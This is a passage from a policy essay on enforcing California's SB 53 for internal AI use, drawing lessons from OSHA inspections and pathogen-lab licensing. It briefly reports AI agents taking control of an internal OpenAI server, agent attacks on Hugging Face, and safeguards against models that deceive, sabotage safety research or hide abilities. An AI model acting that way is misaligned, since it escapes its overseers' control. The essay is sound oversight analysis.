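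Governments can also stop buying from a company. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, 200 times SB 53's maximum fine. This sanction works even if the model involved is not for sale, but a government can also use it for reasons unrelated to safety. In early 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. California would also have to decide whether one skipped review justified dropping a service its own agencies relied on.

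### The enforcement record up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known. The first prominent allegation came in February, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Fortune reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep those models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the Midas Project found no sign that the safeguards were in place before release.

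OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it said the additional safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project had a reasonable case, because an explanation published at release does not settle what the framework already required. But the ambiguous wording could make it hard for the state to prove a breach. No official finding on the allegation is public.

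At a state hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local). The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The strongest action so far is California's November lawsuit, although it rests mainly on older laws. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles a breach of SB 53's framework duty, but a company can have internal policies outside its published framework. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

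The lawsuit also shows that California is willing to act against a company that matters to its economy. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A future attorney general might be more reluctant to risk that income over a breach that harmed nobody.

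The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models in August and has not yet announced a fine under them. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening formal proceedings. On that timetable, a first fine for an AI developer might not come before late 2028.

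## What workplace safety enforcement shows

Officials have few AI cases to learn from, but they have long policed dangerous conduct on private premises. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, has enforced safety rules in factories, warehouses and building sites since the early 1970s. In 22 states and territories, the state or territory's own agency, such as California's Cal/OSHA, does most of this work.

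### How OSHA polices a workplace

Most of OSHA's rules are specific standards. For example, construction employers must generally protect anyone working six feet or more above a lower level. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists missing fall protection as the most common violation in 2024. An inspector can often see whether there is a guardrail.

Where no standard exists, OSHA can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. It relies on this clause for workplace violence, for which it still has no standard 25 years after it was told in an official review to do more. National Law Review's *DOL Inspector General Launches Audit of OSHA’s Workplace Violence Prevention Efforts*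 reports that courts have upheld this approach.

Outside low-hazard industries, employers with more than ten employees must log work injuries and keep the logs for five years. All employers must report a death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Workers can request an inspection without the employer learning their names, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

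OSHA expects 70 to 80 per cent of its inspections in the 2027 financial year to respond to complaints and accidents. The rest target particular hazards, dangerous industries or workplaces with high injury rates. Inspectors normally arrive unannounced, and anyone who warns an employer without permission can go to jail for up to six months. The inspector can then walk through the site, read the logs and interview workers in private, unless the employer insists on a warrant.

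If an inspector finds a violation, OSHA issues a citation, which sets a fine and a deadline for fixing the problem. OSHA must issue it within six months of the violation, even if it learned of the violation late. In *AKM v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out citations for injuries that a company had failed to log, because the failures were more than six months old. A similar limit would suit internal AI use badly, since it would already have expired when Anthropic found its January incident.

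The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation. If it does, an independent federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), decides the case. An employer that contests in good faith usually doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends. If an AI law copied this rule, a developer could keep running an unreviewed agent for months while contesting the citation.

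### One inspection every 191 years

OSHA has very few inspectors for the number of workplaces it covers. The union federation AFL-CIO calculates that federal OSHA could inspect each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*.

| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 618 federal and 1,033 state | EHS Today |
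| Workplaces | 12 million | EHS Today |
| Inspections in the 2025 financial year | 30,283 federal and 38,335 state | OSHA |
| Maximum fine for a serious violation | $16,550 | OSHA |
| Maximum fine for a wilful or repeated violation | $165,514 | OSHA |
| Average federal fine for a serious violation | $4,678 | EHS Today |

If state inspections are included, the average interval between inspections is about 175 years (12 million ÷ 68,618). OSHA's web page gives older figures of 8 million worksites and 1,850 inspectors, which would make the interval shorter but still more than a century. Inspectors visit risky workplaces far more often than average, since about half of federal inspections are in construction, while an ordinary office may never be inspected.

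The interval is probably growing. OSHA planned only 20,855 federal inspections for the 2026 fiscal year, and its federal enforcement staff has fallen by a fifth since 2023. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that nearly 500 of the inspections OSHA carried out may have been barred, and that injury data from employers were missing.

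The maximum fine under SB 53 is about six times OSHA's maximum for a wilful violation. OSHA's fines normally rise with inflation, but they stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the price index used to adjust them (Dave Johnson, *OSHA Penalties Won’t Increase in 2026*, 2026).

### A team for ten developers

There are so few large frontier developers that an agency could visit each of them several times a year, but it would lack people who can interpret agents' records and the legal right to see them. OSHA's staffing is not a useful guide, because at its ratio of inspectors to workplaces, ten developers would share about two and a half hours of one inspector's time a year.

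A better estimate starts from the work. The figures below assume ten developers, each with its relevant records accessible from one site.

| Work | Assumptions | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inspections | Four visits to each developer, each taking four inspectors four weeks, including preparation and reporting | 640 |
| Tips and incidents | Five investigations, each taking six inspectors eight weeks | 240 |
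| Total | | 880 |

If each inspector has 33 weeks a year for this work after leave, training and administration, the agency needs 27 inspectors (880 ÷ 33 ≈ 26.7). Five lawyers and security engineers would bring the team to 32. At $400,000 per person for pay and overheads, the team would cost $12.8 million a year. The AI tools that METR and Redwood Research used to read the Hugging Face records cost about $400,000, so five investigations on that scale would add $2 million.

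The $14.8 million total is close to the $14.2 million that OSHRC has requested for 2027 just to decide contested citations. Divided among the developers, that is about $1.5 million each. Even if the true cost were twice as high, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay about 0.6 per cent of its revenue. If the agency made two regular visits a year instead of four, it would need 17 inspectors.

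Hiring is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Developers can offer experienced researchers much more than $400,000, and an agency that trains its own inspectors may lose them to the companies they inspect. However, a competent auditor can check the dates, so the agency needs its scarce experts only to judge the quality of a review.

### Whether inspections and publicity work

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from California, where Cal/OSHA chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and injury rates there might have fallen anyway.

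Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme, described in Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 per cent. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

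These effects are worthwhile but modest, and most injuries still happened. The studies measured injuries, which happen often enough to count, but nobody could repeat them with ten AI developers and a catastrophe that may never happen. An agency could instead measure whether inspections increased the share of AI agents that passed their review before getting permission, though this would not show whether the reviews made anyone safer.

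Publicizing a fine may improve compliance more than the inspection that led to it. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson, one of Levine's co-authors, compared what happened near workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff, which were otherwise much alike. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

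Publicity could also deter AI developers, because they compete in a small industry and follow one another closely. California loses some of this deterrent when its attorney general will neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety mainly because they feared a costly reaction from their workers. AI researchers can leave for a competitor more easily than roofers can, but they have less reason to leave over a skipped review that did them no harm than roofers have to object to a missing guard rail.

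Regulators also need a violation to report before they can issue a press release. California could publish the results of routine inspections, including the share of reviews each developer completed on time, without naming any unreleased model.

### Injury logs that leave out injuries

OSHA's experience also shows how unreliable a company's own safety records can be. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction site in the north-western United States with separate medical data on their workers' injuries. Contractors with a good safety climate, as measured by a survey of workers, had left out 47 per cent of the injuries they should have logged, while those with a poor one had left out 81 per cent.

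Data from one construction site isn't enough to establish a national rate, but other estimates also suggest a large gap between reported and actual injuries and illnesses. Employers reported nearly 3.1 million in 2024, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true annual number in private industry at 5 million to 7.5 million (both figures from EHS Today).

A company that hides injuries can appear too safe to inspect, because OSHA uses reported injury rates to choose some of its targets. OSHA's targeting programme therefore includes a random sample of workplaces that report low rates, partly to check their figures. An AI agency should do the same with developers whose internal-use summaries never mention a problem, since an empty record could mean either excellent safety work or a team that doesn't write problems down.

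Researchers discovered the missing injuries because doctors and insurers kept their own records. For a skipped AI review, the closest substitute for those records would be a cloud provider's log, which would show only that an agent had run.

### Chemical plants and rare disasters

Chemical plant accidents are a better model for catastrophic risk than falls and cuts, because a plant can go for years without a serious injury and then explode. Since 1992, OSHA has applied a separate standard, process safety management, to sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. The standard requires each company to analyse how its own plant could fail and to control those risks, instead of prescribing one design for every plant.

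Several of its duties translate easily to internal AI use.

| Duty at a chemical plant | Possible duty for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years | Assess each model in internal use, at much shorter intervals |
| Carry out a safety review before starting a new or significantly modified unit | Review an agent before it gets permission to start training runs |
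| Follow a written procedure before changing chemicals, equipment or operating methods | Check the risks before retraining a model or connecting it to new tools |
| Start investigating within 48 hours any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release | Investigate an agent that takes control of a server, even if it harms nobody |

The third duty addresses one of the gaps that Kwon and Casper identified, where a developer assesses a system once and then keeps changing it. The fourth would have mattered at OpenAI, whose staff found on 5 July that agents controlled an internal server. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day the hacking tests resumed. But after a near miss, the chemical standard only requires the company to investigate, not to tell OSHA or stop work in the meantime.

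These duties did not prevent the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP's own procedure required a safety review before the restart, but nobody carried it out. Managers allowed the restart even though staff had reported faulty instruments.

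The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but cannot impose fines, found in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that OSHA carried out too few thorough, planned inspections of process safety and had too few inspectors qualified to do them. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after workers had died, without identifying the danger of a catastrophe. Low personal injury rates had also reassured BP's managers, but those rates count accidents such as falls and are a poor guide to whether a tower will overflow.

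After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 violations and fined BP over $21 million. Four years later it proposed another $87 million in fines, partly because BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix. An inspector who asked for the safety review before the restart would have found that there wasn't one. The inspector would not have needed special knowledge of chemistry, but would have needed to know that the restart was coming and that BP's procedure required a review.

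An inspector of AI developers who looks only at reported incidents could repeat the mistake OSHA made at Texas City. A developer may go three years without a critical safety incident and still skip the reviews meant to prevent one. Inspectors should visit when something changes inside the company, such as a new model or a new permission for agents, and the company would have to tell the agency about these changes in advance.

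### Where the comparison breaks down

OSHA's methods for gathering evidence are the ones that best fit internal AI use. The conduct takes place on private premises, the employer keeps most of the records, and employees who complain have legal protection. The Californian trials suggest that even a single inspection can change behaviour for years under these conditions.

The main weakness of the comparison is that OSHA can learn of violations through workers' injuries. A worker with a crushed hand goes to hospital, tells colleagues and may file an insurance claim. A skipped review of a coding agent produces none of these signals. If most OSHA inspections begin with a complaint or an accident, an AI agency that copied OSHA's methods might carry out very few inspections.

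The best reply is that OSHA needs these signals largely because it must choose which of millions of workplaces to inspect. An agency that oversees ten developers can visit all of them on a schedule. It can also require them to record near misses, as chemical plants must. This reply is stronger for skipped reviews, which inspectors can find by comparing dates, than for near misses, because the company decides what counts as a near miss and may not notice when one happens.

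AI also changes much faster than OSHA can write standards. Congress's audit office found in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012) that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a new standard. At that pace, a detailed rule for today's coding agents would be obsolete before it took effect.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the procedure into law and leaving the technical details to the developer, as the chemical standard does. A requirement to review every agent before it can start a training run can remain useful even if the agents change completely. Unlike the chemical standard, SB 53 lets the developer choose the procedures.

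A general duty could cover dangers that the legislature had not foreseen. The legislature might prohibit a developer from using a model internally in a way that creates a catastrophic risk which the developer recognises and could feasibly reduce. The company's test report could prove that it knew of the danger, even if it had made no commitment about that danger in its framework. But lawyers would argue over what was feasible, and the duty would work only if another rule required the tests.

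## What laboratory licensing shows

Under a licensing system, nobody may start the work until an official has approved it, whereas OSHA lets a factory open without approval and looks for violations afterwards. Working without a licence is an offence in itself, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the work was dangerous. If a licensed organisation breaks the rules, the regulator can suspend or withdraw its licence.

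Licensing would change what the state has to prove in the case of the research group that let a coding agent start training runs without the promised review. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to obtain the company's review file and show what its framework required. If the state had a licensing law, an official could check the state's own records for the agent's approval. If the agent had started a training run without approval, the company would have broken the law, whatever it had promised in its framework.

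The United States already licenses work with dangerous pathogens, which also takes place where the public cannot watch.

### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture have run the Federal Select Agent Program together since 2003. The program covers a list of pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* sets out CDC's rules as they stood in August 2026.

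A laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it may possess anything on the list. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, named pathogens and specific activities. The laboratory must get approval before changing any of these. Under a separate criminal law, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed pathogen without registration can go to prison for up to five years.

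The FBI checks the records of everyone who could get hold of a pathogen, including people who do not work with it. Each laboratory also names a Responsible Official, who must be on site, have the authority to ensure compliance, and arrange an internal inspection every year.

The laboratory keeps an inventory that records who took each sample out of storage, when and why. It logs every entry to the rooms where it keeps or uses the pathogens, and has to explain any discrepancy in writing. Some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug, need separate approval even at a registered laboratory.

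Government inspectors may arrive unannounced and copy any relevant record. The laboratory must immediately report a theft, a loss or a "release", which includes exposing a worker to a pathogen even if the worker stays healthy.

If inspectors find serious problems, the programme can ask for a corrective plan, inspect more often, or suspend all or part of the laboratory's registration. A suspended laboratory must stop the work at once. If the programme revokes a registration, the laboratory cannot do the work while it appeals. The fines are fairly small, so laboratories probably fear suspension more. In 2002 Congress set the maximum fine at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

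### The record in 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in its annual report for 2024, the latest available.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported releases | 273, of which 190 came from unregistered laboratories |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
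| Organisations referred for a possible fine | 1 |

The programme averages almost one inspection a year per registered organisation, which OSHA could never do. Unregistered laboratories can report releases because a hospital, for example, may find a listed pathogen in a patient's sample. None of the releases made anyone ill.

Laboratories must give staff the numbers of the programme's confidential hotlines, but the hotlines have received at most five reports a year since 2015. Either there is little to report or people rarely report it. An AI regulator should therefore not expect many tips just because it offers employees an anonymous channel.

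Laboratories now report far more incidents than they did in the programme's early years. HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible for the programme, told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2024 there were 282. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but greater carelessness is unlikely to explain a 13-fold increase. Many laboratories probably did not report accidents in the early years.

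### Texas A&M: an outside group finds an infection

A laboratory at Texas A&M University failed to report an infection. In February 2006, a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after leaning into an aerosol chamber to clean it. The university had not obtained approval for her to work with the bacterium, according to the Sun Journal. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* reports that the CDC inspected the laboratory that year while an employee was at home sick, but nobody told the inspectors about the infection.

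The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, was looking into laboratories that hoped to host a new federal biodefence centre (CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). It learned of the infection from university records it requested under Texas's public information law. The university reported the infection to CDC in April 2007, a year after the illness was confirmed. It then emerged that three other researchers had tested positive for exposure to Q fever, another disease caused by a listed bacterium.

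On 30 June 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all work with listed pathogens. Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the order affected five laboratories and 120 employees, and that the CDC had never before halted all such research at a site pending an inspection. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

Licensing helped CDC stop the work but not discover the infection. The Sunshine Project could discover it only because Texas A&M is a public university, subject to public records law. Nobody can use such a law to demand a private AI developer's files.

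### Fort Detrick: inspectors find a failing safeguard

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, works with some of the most dangerous pathogens on the list. In May 2018 a flood wrecked the steam plant that sterilised its waste water, and the institute switched to a chemical system. When CDC inspected in June 2019, it found that staff were not consistently following the new procedures and that the system had leaked inside the building. CDC suspended the institute's registration in July. The Army said that no pathogen had escaped. Research restarted in stages from November.

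This is the most encouraging of the three cases for an AI regulator, because inspectors found a weak safeguard before anyone was known to have been hurt. But those inspectors could see the new equipment and watch staff use it, whereas an AI developer can change an agent's permissions in seconds without altering anything an inspector would see on a tour of the office.

### Reedley: a garden hose leads to an unlicensed laboratory

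In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a laboratory run by Prestige Biotech, a company with no licence to do business in the state. It held nearly 1,000 mice and many vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV. The case became widely known in July 2023. Federal prosecutors later charged the man who ran the laboratory with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to regulators.

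CDC visited the laboratory in May 2023 and reported no sign of pathogens on the Select Agent Program's list. A House committee objected that CDC had not tested any samples, even though local officials had seen a freezer labelled "Ebola". If the laboratory held none of the listed pathogens, it did not need to register with the program. It also had no federal research grant, so the conditions attached to such grants did not apply.

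A licensing office knows about the organisations that apply, so it may find the others only by luck. This is a smaller problem for frontier AI, since a very large training run is hard to hide. A much more likely problem is that a licensed developer would use a model or agent it had not declared.

Pathogen laboratories have a similar problem with forgotten samples. CDC's proposed rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) counts at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that had discovered listed pathogens or toxins they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples had belonged to scientists who had since left, and some had obsolete names. In September 2026 CDC asked for comments on a new form for reporting these discoveries, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). An AI company could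 just as easily forget an old agent that still has permission to start training runs.

### What government auditors criticised

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found weaknesses in the programme. In 2016 it examined cases in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. An Army laboratory in Utah had unknowingly sent out live anthrax for years. The programme knew of ten such failures between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found another eleven. The programme had not asked laboratories to identify these failures on the reporting form.

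A year later GAO questioned the programme's independence, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture also run laboratories that it regulates. The agencies had reduced this conflict of interest by having the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, but GAO found that they had not formally assessed the remaining risks. GAO also said that the programme did not ensure that its inspections focused on the most dangerous work and had no joint workforce plan.

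Some of this has changed. Since 2017, laboratories have had to test their methods for killing pathogens, investigate failures and keep a signed certificate for each treated batch. The programme's annual report now lists inspections aimed at the parts of a laboratory with the highest risk of violations. But CDC and the Department of Agriculture still run the programme. A government that licensed AI developers would have a different conflict of interest, because its departments buy the developers' models.

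### Privately funded research

Most other federal controls on risky pathogen research are conditions of federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Under his executive order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the previous policy on such research, but the office missed the September 2025 deadline.

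These conditions have little effect on a private laboratory that takes no federal money. It may be able to make an unlisted virus more contagious without asking any federal agency for permission. The order recognised this gap and called for a strategy to control privately funded research, including new legislation if necessary. The Risky Research Review Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a board to approve high-risk research, but the board would cover only research funded by the government.

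The Select Agent Program's rules apply to work with the pathogens on its list no matter who pays for it, and 17 per cent of registered organisations are commercial companies. AI rules would also have to apply regardless of who pays, because the largest developers fund most of their research themselves.

### Which parts would work for AI?

A licence for internal use could borrow much from the programme, but some of the programme's rules depend on a pathogen being a physical thing in a known place.

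| Rule for pathogens | Possible rule for internal AI use | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Register before possessing a listed pathogen | Register before training or using a frontier model | Well, because there are few developers; New York's register is a start |
| Name a Responsible Official | Name a person who can stop any agent | Well |
| Report a release even if nobody is ill | Report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt | Well, if the company notices it |
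| Suspend all or part of a registration | Suspend a model's use or an agent's permissions | Well on paper, but officials must check that the company has obeyed |
| Keep an inventory of samples | Keep an inventory of models and permissions | Partly, because copies are too numerous to list |
| Vet everyone with access | Vet staff who can change permissions or copy the weights | Partly, because an AI agent has no criminal record to check |
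| Get approval for certain experiments | Get approval before an agent can start training runs | Partly, because there could be thousands of requests |
| Regulate a list of named pathogens | Regulate a list of dangerous models | Poorly, because a model's abilities can change after it is listed |

An AI inventory could work even though models can be copied, because it could list each model and its permitted uses without counting the copies running. The laboratory programme does not count bacteria, which also multiply. Its inventory covers pathogen samples in long-term storage and records who uses them. Suspending a model's use would be harder to check. CDC can lock a freezer or have its contents destroyed, but a developer told to stop using a model could keep a copy running under another name.

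A bigger problem is that the use a regulator wants to control can look like ordinary work. A laboratory that grows anthrax needs special rooms and equipment, which an inspector can check. An engineer can use the same model at the same desk to fix a bug and to design the model's successor. Licensing the model would not distinguish between these uses. Licensing particular permissions would work better, because an agent cannot start a training run on the company's cluster without permission to use it.

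In 2024 the programme reviewed and approved 960 changes to registrations, about four for each organisation. If ten AI developers each gave 200 agents permission to start training runs in a year, and every agent needed approval, officials would have to decide 2,000 cases. Delays could also be serious. Two laboratories that applied to register in 2022 were still waiting at the end of 2024, when an AI model from 2022 would have been obsolete. Officials could instead approve a type of agent once, with conditions, and require a new application only if the company wanted to give those agents more power. But the company would then decide whether a new agent fitted the approved type, and might decide too generously.

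Even the list of regulated pathogens has to be debated regularly. CDC proposed removing the *Brucella* bacteria that cause brucellosis because the disease is treatable and rarely kills, and the list in force in August 2026 no longer includes them. If a worker caught brucellosis at Texas A&M today, these rules would not require the university to tell CDC. One commenter had warned that hospitals would stop reporting such exposures, so the number of reported releases may fall without laboratories becoming safer. A list of AI models would have to change far more often, and developers would have much more money at stake in each decision.

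A licence would give officials a stronger reason to demand records, because a developer that refused could lose its permission to do the work. The developer might challenge the demands in court, as the hotel owners did in *Patel*. The right to see records would not be enough if officials looked only at the files of approved agents. CDC's inspectors had that right at Texas A&M but did not know there was an infection to ask about. Inspectors at an AI company would also have to check the scheduler's records for unapproved agents.

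## Are unenforceable rules worse than none?

Even with licences, inspections and good records, officials would miss some breaches. A reviewer can sign a form without reading the test results, and a company can leave an agent off its inventory. One response is that a legislature should not pass a rule it cannot enforce, because the rule would do more harm than good. That argument has four premises:

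1. Officials will not detect breaches of the rule.
2. Undetected breaches will be common.
3. The rule will cause harm that would not happen without it.
4. That harm will be greater than the good the rule does.

The argument needs all four. If companies secretly ignored a rule and nothing else changed, the rule would be useless but no worse than having none. The research group that let a coding agent start training runs without the promised review might have skipped that review even if SB 53 had never passed. A critic therefore has to show that the law made something worse.

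### Five harms that critics describe

Several prominent critics of AI laws have made parts of the argument, usually about something other than internal use, but none appears to have made all of it.

One possible harm is false reassurance. If people believe that the law makes developers review their agents, they may stop asking whether they do. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". But his reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not claim that breaches would go undetected, and he called for consequences that were "clear and enforceable".

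*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies respond to risk-based regulation by reducing their formal exposure instead of the actual danger, for instance by switching to similar but less visible practices. Regulation then seems to succeed while the harm reappears elsewhere.

A rule can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because they spend time on reviews that a cheating competitor skips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about agreements between countries, says that a party that cheats might interrupt its AI systems less often and spend less computing power on supervising them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that if providers have to prove their own compliance, the cost may keep new companies out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. This is a smaller problem under SB 53, whose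 main duties apply only to large developers.

Leaving one law unenforced may weaken respect for others. Albert Einstein, who visited the United States during Prohibition, wrote in 1921 that nothing did more to destroy respect for the government than passing laws it could not enforce. By the same reasoning, engineers who watch their company ignore a duty to review agents might take its privacy duties less seriously. Nobody seems to have tested this at AI developers.

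Another worry is that if most companies break a rule, officials can enforce it only against the one they dislike. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that federal officials could impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, published reasons or a route of appeal. It feared that a government might use this power against a company it considered "too woke". But Cato was objecting to officials who act without a rule, and it wanted clearer limits on their power. It did not discuss undetectable breaches.

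Finally, a weak rule may take the place of a better one. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step, but fears that Congress could lock in a similar national standard and then take years to update it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue more generally that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time. They see this as a reason to build in safeguards early.

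### Would undetected breaches be common?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers skip reviews. The attorney general's office, which is suing OpenAI, said that agent attacks like the one on Hugging Face "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times. The office was not talking about skipped reviews.

People often obey laws they could safely break. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate said they broke the law less often, and their view of the authorities mattered more than whether they expected to be caught. However, the study relied on self-reports, and a company under pressure to release a model may not behave as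 individuals do.

*Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) used tax records to study a local Protestant church tax in Germany that the church had never enforced. About a fifth of those who owed the tax paid at least the full amount. When the researchers sent letters saying the church would check, more people paid, and the threat did not seem to discourage those who would have paid anyway.

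People report more of their income when the tax authority has an outside record of it. The US tax authority estimated that, for 2014 to 2016, people failed to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income for which the authority had little or no other information.

If developers behaved like these taxpayers, they would often break a rule that left no outside record, but some would follow it. The premise that undetected breaches will be common is therefore plausible for careless or skipped reviews. The rule could still have an effect, because developers who carried out even a third of the reviews they would otherwise have skipped might find some dangerous agents.

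Companies may also have more reason than taxpayers to obey the law. A review can protect the developer itself, whose servers are often the first thing a misbehaving agent can reach. But Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found little evidence that a new law alone deters companies.

### How a law can matter without a fine

In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a law can change behaviour by changing what people expect of one another. Few people are fined for littering, but someone who drops rubbish knows that others will disapprove and that the law supports their disapproval. Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) explains two ways this can work. A law can help people coordinate, as drivers do when they all keep to one side of the road. It can also give people information, for instance that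 lawmakers consider something dangerous or that most of the public disapproves of it.

Both effects could occur inside an AI developer. A safety researcher who asks a research manager to delay an agent for a week can point to a legal duty, and the company's lawyers will probably agree. The manager may also be more willing to wait if she expects rival companies to do the same.

There is some evidence from Switzerland that a rule can change behaviour without a serious penalty. Several cantons made voting compulsory but charged only a symbolic fine for not voting, and *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007) found that turnout fell significantly after cantons abolished the duty. But Swiss villagers could see which of their neighbours went to vote, whereas rival developers cannot see one another's reviews and have to guess whether the others comply.

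### When parents treated a fine as a price

A small penalty can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) first counted late pick-ups for four weeks at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | While the fine applied | After its removal |
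|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had worried about some unspecified but more serious consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was paying a few dollars.

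In France, a different kind of fine seemed to have the opposite effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 municipal after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. From January 2013 the town charged late parents an amount that rose with the delay and the family's income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. It first consulted parents and explained how lateness burdened the staff. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town made all these changes together, so the study can't show which mattered most, and a comparison of two years in one town can't rule out other causes.

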